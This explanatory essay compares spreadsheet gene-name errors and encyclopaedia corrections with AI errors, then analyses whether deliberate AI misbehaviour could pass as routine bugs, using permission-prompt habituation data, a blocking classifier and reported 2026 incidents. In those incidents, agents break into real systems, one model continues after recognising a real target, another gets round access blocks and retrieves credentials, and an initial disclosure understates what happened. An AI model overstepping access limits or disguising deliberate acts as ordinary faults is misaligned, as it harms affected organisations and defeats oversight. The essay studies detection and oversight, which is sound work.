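Scientists refer to genes by short symbols, such as *MARCH1* and *SEPT2*. If someone types or pastes *MARCH1* into an ordinary Excel cell, Excel converts it to a date and displays 1-Mar. Changing the cell's format to text doesn't restore the name. Excel stores dates as a count of days from the start of 1900, so a *MARCH1* entered in 2016 becomes 42430. Once the user saves the file, the original name is gone. Other information in the same row may identify the gene, but 1-Mar alone could stand for either *MARCH1* or *MARC1*.

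*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) searched files that accompanied papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6%) contained gene names that Excel had converted. Even in the journal that had published the first warning in 2004, the figure was 13.8%. A reviewer could have found these errors in seconds by sorting a copy of the column, which brings the converted names to the top. In some files the errors were in the first few rows, so probably nobody had looked.

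The survey attracted a lot of attention, and the researchers who ran it expected the problem to shrink. A follow-up, *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021), found errors in 30.9% of 11,117 papers. The higher rate doesn't mean the problem had grown, because the new survey covered many more journals and also caught names that had become five-digit numbers. But the share stayed between 28% and 33% every year from 2014 to 2020, with no lasting fall after 2016.

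Geneticists could have switched programs. Ziemann and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that Google Sheets left gene names alone when people typed or pasted them. Yet the share of genomics papers that came with gene lists in Excel files rose from 4.7% in 2014 to 8.0% in 2020. Some of those researchers may have used another program and saved the result in Excel's format, but the figures don't suggest that many people abandoned the format because of the flaw. By the time of the 2021 survey, Google Sheets was converting gene names too. LibreOffice, a free alternative that had shared the flaw in 2016, no longer did.

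Staying with Excel made sense for most of these people. It did many other things well, they could avoid the conversion by formatting cells as text first, and much of the harm from a corrupted name fell on whoever reused the list. Some scientists also argue that the errors make little difference to a paper's conclusions. Abeysooriya and colleagues reply that the errors reflect a larger problem with spreadsheets, which can introduce mistakes without warning among thousands of rows.

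Microsoft didn't answer complaints quickly either. In June 2021, Xiao asked on the company's support forum how to turn off Excel's automatic conversion of text to dates (*disable automatic text-to-date conversion in Excel*, 2021). A volunteer moderator replied within an hour, but Excel had no such setting.

By then the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which approves names for human genes, had agreed new symbols with the researchers who studied the affected genes. In *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022), committee members say they changed 27 symbols to avoid the conversion, including *MARCH1*, which became *MARCHF1*. Gizmodo's *Microsoft fixes Excel feature that forced scientists to rename human genes* (2023) dates the change to 2020, sixteen years after the original warning.

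Renaming human genes couldn't solve the whole problem. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 gene names that Excel still turned into dates, from 104 kinds of organism including animals, plants and fungi. The risk also depends on the user's language. *TAMM41* seems to have become a date in January because the Finnish word for January is *tammikuu*. Old names also persist in existing files. *Gene Updater*, a paper about a repair tool, reports date errors in 28 of 81 files containing gene names, all published by a group of journals in June 2022. That sample is small, and many of the researchers had probably begun their work before the new names spread.

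Microsoft made its setting broadly available in October 2023, after testing an earlier version since 2022, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). Chirag Fifadra, a product manager on the Excel team, wrote that the company wanted to address "customers' frustration" with automatic conversion. Complaints therefore seem to have worked, though perhaps not the geneticists' alone. The setting also stops Excel from deleting zeros at the start of a number and from cutting long numbers to 15 digits, which can ruin a credit card number. A flaw that affects only a small group of customers may go unfixed until the same fix also solves more common problems.

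The fix protects only people who know about the problem, because Excel still converts data unless the user turns the feature off, as Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions* explains. This default is reasonable, since a typical user who enters MARCH1 probably means the date. But the same page warns that even with the feature off, Excel may convert entries with a hyphen, such as JAN-1. That could include Oct-4, which The Conversation's *Excel autocorrect errors still plague genetic research raising concerns over scientific rigour* lists among the names at risk.

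### Correction by volunteers and by paid staff

Almost any reader can edit a Wikipedia article, so Wikipedia doesn't depend on a vendor to fix its mistakes. *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Giles, 2005), published in the journal Nature that December, compared Wikipedia with the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which experts and professional editors produce. Nature's news staff asked independent scholars to review 50 pairs of articles on scientific topics.

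The Signpost's *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005) reports that reviewers found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica across the 42 topics in the final comparison, or 3.9 and 2.9 per article. These included omissions and misleading statements. The reviewers also found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts.

Britannica accused Nature of misrepresentation, sloppiness and indifference to scholarly standards, and asked it to retract its article comparing Britannica with Wikipedia. Nature (2006) refused and called the comparison fair. The error totals need careful interpretation because they depend on what each reviewer counted as an error and are not adjusted for article length. If Wikipedia's articles were about a third longer than Britannica's, the two encyclopaedias had the same number of errors per word.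 The totals also describe Wikipedia as it was in 2005, and people have been editing it since.

Switching encyclopaedias wouldn't have helped much with difficult topics. The blog post *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis* reports a correlation of 0.574 between Wikipedia's and Britannica's error counts on the same topics. This may be because some subjects are harder to write about, or because some reviewers were stricter. The blogger hoped someone would soon fix Wikipedia's article on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, which had unusually many errors.

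One knowledgeable reader can correct a Wikipedia article for everyone who reads it later, but a geneticist who repairs a column in Excel fixes only that file. Correcting an AI assistant's answer is much like repairing the file, since the next user may get the same wrong answer. AI vendors would find it hard to copy Wikipedia's method because an assistant writes new text for each request, leaving no shared page to correct. Open editing also works only when someone notices the error, and Nature's reviewers found 162 errors in Wikipedia that readers had been free to correct.

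Some organisations pay people to correct their tools' errors. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined dictated medical notes produced with both software and professional transcriptionists. Suppose the software gets 25 words wrong in a note and the transcriptionist fixes 20 of them. The doctor sees only five errors, but the hospital has paid to fix the other 20, so it has a reason to prefer more accurate software even if its doctors never complain.

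Geneticists spent hours repairing their files by hand, but a laboratory wouldn't normally receive a bill for that time. The same is true of a software company whose developers check AI-written code as part of their ordinary work. If the company recorded the hours they spent on corrections, it could compare tools by how much time their errors take to fix.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Spreadsheets are a weaker guide to what AI vendors face than their long history suggests, because users make most of the errors. Thorne and Collins attributed only 6 of their 121 cases to the software's own limits or silent conversions. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on human error, says people wrongly blame most spreadsheet errors on the technology or on sloppiness. Mistyping a formula is no good reason to leave Excel, but customers have a much better reason to leave an AI vendor whose product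 invents a source, even if a court holds the lawyer who cited it responsible.

The gene names are a closer parallel, but AI users probably won't have to wait nineteen years for a fix, as Excel users did for a setting to turn off the conversion. Vendors now release new models every few months, and each release is a chance to remove a flaw. Excel's developers also had to protect a feature that many customers wanted, whereas hardly anyone wants an invented citation. But frequent releases can also bring flaws back. Google Sheets began converting gene names it had previously left alone, and GPT-5.1 invented more legal citations than an earlier model.

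Workarounds are also harder with AI. Excel converts a given name the same way each time, so a committee could list the vulnerable names and change them. Nobody can list every question that will lead a language model to invent an answer, and what users learn about one model's weaknesses may be out of date when the next one is released.

AI errors are also often harder to spot than spreadsheet errors. An invented court case has a plausible title and reference and sits in a well-written paragraph, so it stands out less than a date in a column of gene names. The difference is one of degree, since the wrong average in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet looked normal too. If people miss four in ten spreadsheet errors even when they are looking for them, it would be unwise to assume that they catch nearly all of an AI assistant's errors.

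Publishing a method for finding Excel's errors doesn't make later ones harder to find. Ziemann's team could share how it detected converted gene names, and the same check would still work on new spreadsheets. But training a language model against the errors people find can teach it to make errors that the same check misses. A fall in detected errors is therefore stronger evidence of improvement for a spreadsheet than for an AI model.

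Publicity doesn't fix a flaw by itself, and this is the lesson most likely to carry over to AI tools. Geneticists had a published warning, a quick check and a rival program without the problem, yet about three in ten papers with gene lists in Excel still contained errors. Each author had little to gain from checking, and AI users are often in the same position when their mistakes harm other people instead of them. A fix that works by default helps those users more than an optional one, which mostly helps people who were already careful.

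Researchers could also use the method of the gene-name surveys to better measure AI errors that users miss. Charlotin's database of court cases can't give an error rate, but Ziemann's team could calculate one because it searched every gene list it could find, whether or not anyone had complained. For law, researchers could take a random sample of court filings each year and look up every citation. If the share with invented cases stayed the same after several years of fines and new models, we would know that neither had solved the problem.

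## Whether routine errors can hide deliberate misbehaviour

When Excel turns a gene name into a date, users assume the error is unintentional. Users of coding agents treat broken code and false success reports the same way. They expect these errors and often fix them without asking what caused them. If an AI system misbehaved deliberately, they might mistake it for another bug.

Customers can't punish deliberate misbehaviour that they mistake for an ordinary fault. The argument is about whether people would recognise such misbehaviour, and it doesn't assume that any AI system has deliberately acted against its developers' wishes where they wouldn't look.

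### One deliberate act among fifty failures

Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times. Fifty runs fail for innocent reasons, such as a misread instruction. In another run, the agent deliberately misbehaves in a way that looks just like those failures. The chance that a failure picked at random is the deliberate one is 1 in 51, or about 2%. If only five runs had failed innocently, the chance would be 1 in 6, or about 17%.

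Now suppose a reviewer investigates a failure only if the chance that it was deliberate is above 10%. The reviewer would investigate all six failures in the second case and none of the 51 in the first. The agent's deliberate misbehaviour was the same in both cases, but in the first it had enough bugs that investigating didn't seem worthwhile.

A 10% threshold makes sense if missing a deliberate act loses ten times as many hours as investigating a failure takes, for example 30 hours rather than three. If a missed act lost 3,000 hours, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, and the reviewer should investigate all 51 failures, spending 153 hours to prevent a much larger loss. The argument is therefore weakest where the stakes are highest, as long as the reviewer takes the whole loss into account. If the reviewer bears only 30 of the 3,000 hours, the threshold returns to 10%.

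The example also assumes that the failures contain no clues. Suppose the agent uses a password nobody gave it in 80% of deliberate acts but only 4% of innocent failures. About two of the 50 innocent failures would involve such a password, and the chance that a failure involving one was deliberate would be 0.8 in 2.8, or about 29%. This clue would more than offset the effect of the extra 45 bugs. Test gaming often leaves a similar clue, because anyone can read the code that gives special answers to the tests. Taylor's log of the failed migration contained no such clue.

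### How errors keep people checking

Frequent errors also give people a reason to stay alert. In Lijo's model, people stop checking once errors become rare enough. By this reasoning, users are more likely to miss deliberate misbehaviour in a reliable tool than in an error-prone one.

Both effects can be real, because a reviewer has to notice a failure before deciding whether to investigate it. The table uses invented percentages to show how they might combine in the example of 1,000 runs.

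| | Failures people notice | Noticed failures they investigate | Chance of uncovering the deliberate act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 innocent failures, close checking | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 5 innocent failures, some checking | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 5 innocent failures, hardly any checking | 5% | 100% | 5% |

A more reliable agent makes deliberate misbehaviour easier to uncover in the second row and harder in the third. The difference depends on how much less carefully people check the agent's work as it improves.

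### Approving requests out of habit

Claude Code provides some evidence on how far people relax. It can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and each request works like an alarm. If nearly all the commands are harmless, nearly all the alarms are false, and users may respond to them less and less, which psychologists call habituation.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%, though the company may have measured it differently.

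Careful users could also approve 97% of requests. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.9%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. But people can also reject a plan because they would have done the job differently, and they have less reason to object to a request to run the tests.

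An experiment in the same post is more informative. A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

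The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who approved everything quickly. Habituation can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Developers may be more careful with their own code than the testers were in an environment built for the study.

Anthropic also had a product to promote, as it was about to make "auto mode" the default for many customers. In auto mode, a second AI system, called a classifier, decides whether to allow each command. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This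 comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

The testers had got used to harmless requests, not to errors, so their results support the worry that people stop paying attention when little goes wrong. The results don't show whether someone who noticed a dangerous command would dismiss it as a bug.

Many users have turned off most permission requests. Anthropic says 62% have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. But people can stop approving each step and still supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often when something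 seemed unusual. That is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it offers little protection against acts that seem normal, which are the ones the argument is about.

A classifier can pick out actions that are suspicious enough for a reviewer to investigate. In tests Anthropic described in the earlier post, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and 83% of a small set of real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would block about four harmless actions out of every 1,000, and usually the dangerous one. About one in six blocked actions would then be dangerous, so even a reviewer who ignores actions with less than a 10% chance of being dangerous would have reason to investigate.

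Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, misjudge the consequences, follow instructions planted by an attacker, or be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. The classifier is designed to block the action whatever the reason, so it can protect customers without anyone working out the agent's motive. But Anthropic tuned it for overeagerness and honest mistakes, and it may catch fewer deliberate acts.

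Blocking an action also doesn't reveal why the agent tried it. Anthropic writes that it doesn't currently see misaligned models in practice, though it tests every model it releases for misalignment. We could put more weight on this claim if we knew how the company distinguishes an overeager agent from one with its own goals. Carlsmith had no rigorous way to do this.

### Normalization of deviance

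Standards can also slip without anyone misjudging a particular failure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". As Willison explains it, when organisations ignore safety rules without consequences, ignoring them becomes part of their culture, and this can work well until it suddenly fails. People have partly blamed this process for the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*.

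Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in an essay that Willison recommended in December 2025. Willison had been worrying about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. He wondered whether anyone would care before an attack caused serious economic harm and made headlines. Willison was writing about attacks, but the same concern could apply to a system that misbehaved without an attacker.

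If skipping a check carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, someone who skips it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. Each time nothing goes wrong, the check seems less necessary, even though the risk hasn't changed. Unlike the reviewer in the earlier example, who makes a defensible decision based on the odds, people who skip checks this way lose track of the odds altogether.

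Claude Code users may be going through something similar. In June 2026, about half of command-line users had set rules that let it run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Some had probably learned which commands were safe. But Anthropic says many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, and it's hard to see how experience could have shown that to be safe.

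### Break-ins that companies found months later

In two sets of incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems, and the agents' developers took months to find out. These incidents provide a rough test of whether people mistake serious misbehaviour for ordinary faults.

| | Claude models | OpenAI agent, Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | From April | 18 June |
| Developer found it | 23–24 July | By 12 August |
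| Developer sent a notification | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of it | 30 July | 24 September |

The first set of incidents happened during security tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude's task was to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests had misunderstood each other. Three Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

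Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Nobody seems to have seen the break-ins in April, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone mistook them for a bug. Only six of the 141,006 test runs under review involved break-ins, so someone reading 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one of the six. Staff found all six quickly once they searched for internet access, which they could do without judging the models' motives.

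Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. This is plausible, because the models were instructed to break in and believed for much of the time that the targets were simulated.

But the models responded differently from one another to signs that the targets were real. The newest model stopped when it concluded that it had broken into a real system. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real target, but only partly explains why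 it continued.

Anthropic concedes that there is no perfectly clear line between the two kinds of failure, and said it was discussing an independent review with METR. Shorter accounts omit much of this detail. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. Someone who read only that entry would have no reason to ask about the models' behaviour.

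### How Australia learned of the Medicare break-in

OpenAI's agent was trying to answer a question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates this to 18 June and quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent met blocks and found a way around them. The model was experimental, and OpenAI didn't intend to release it.

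OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its response. It had found the break-in during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said the review concerned "misaligned model activity", so by August OpenAI was looking for bad behaviour by its models as well as technical faults.

The Australian authorities got a different impression. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released in November. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an address where members of the public send tips about security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the email the next day, spent several days confirming the flaw and rated its impact as low. The government's own specialists,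 the AI Safety Institute, heard about the break-in on 19 September, after someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved them. The agency's security chief replied that staff had first worked on verifying the problem, fixing it and searching for other activity.

OpenAI's staff also seem to have thought about the disclosure in technical terms. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that people "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

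This case partly supports the argument, since an agency treated an AI agent's unauthorised break-in as a routine website security flaw. But there was a flaw to fix, and it was clear from the email that an OpenAI model had found and used it. Familiarity with AI errors doesn't explain the response either, because the break-in was the first of its kind in Australia. The wording of the email and the inbox it went to are better explanations.

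The first description also affected how serious the break-in seemed. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. OpenAI later said that the model did retrieve credentials, in a statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The officials who rated the impact as low had relied at least partly on an incomplete account.

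### Whether people first took the incidents for faults

For much of the delay, nobody had noticed a failure that they could mistake for a routine error. The Medicare break-in went unnoticed for almost two months. Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

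ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI says it spent the further month before it told Australia "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information. The delay in disclosure would have happened whether OpenAI thought of the break-in as a bug or as misalignment.

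The events before the Hugging Face attack fit the argument most closely. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board, but the company says the wider implications for containment and alignment "were not yet understood". Staff treated these warning signs as less serious than they were, but we don't know whether they would have reacted differently if their agents had usually behaved perfectly.

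Searching for misbehaviour is expensive, which helps explain why companies waited for a reason to do it. In October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of old records, partly with AI models. Live monitoring seems to have shortened the delay. Kwon said the company now gets an alarm when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that this had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours.

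Neither the Claude incidents nor the Medicare break-in shows that a model deliberately hid anything. OpenAI says its agent was still looking for the spending figures when it went through the website's internal files, and Anthropic says its models were still trying to complete their tests. Late discovery isn't evidence of concealment, since the records existed all along and staff found the break-ins when they searched. But both companies were searching for unauthorised access, which wouldn't have uncovered a deliberate act that looked like an ordinary coding mistake, so we can't use the results to estimate how common such acts are.
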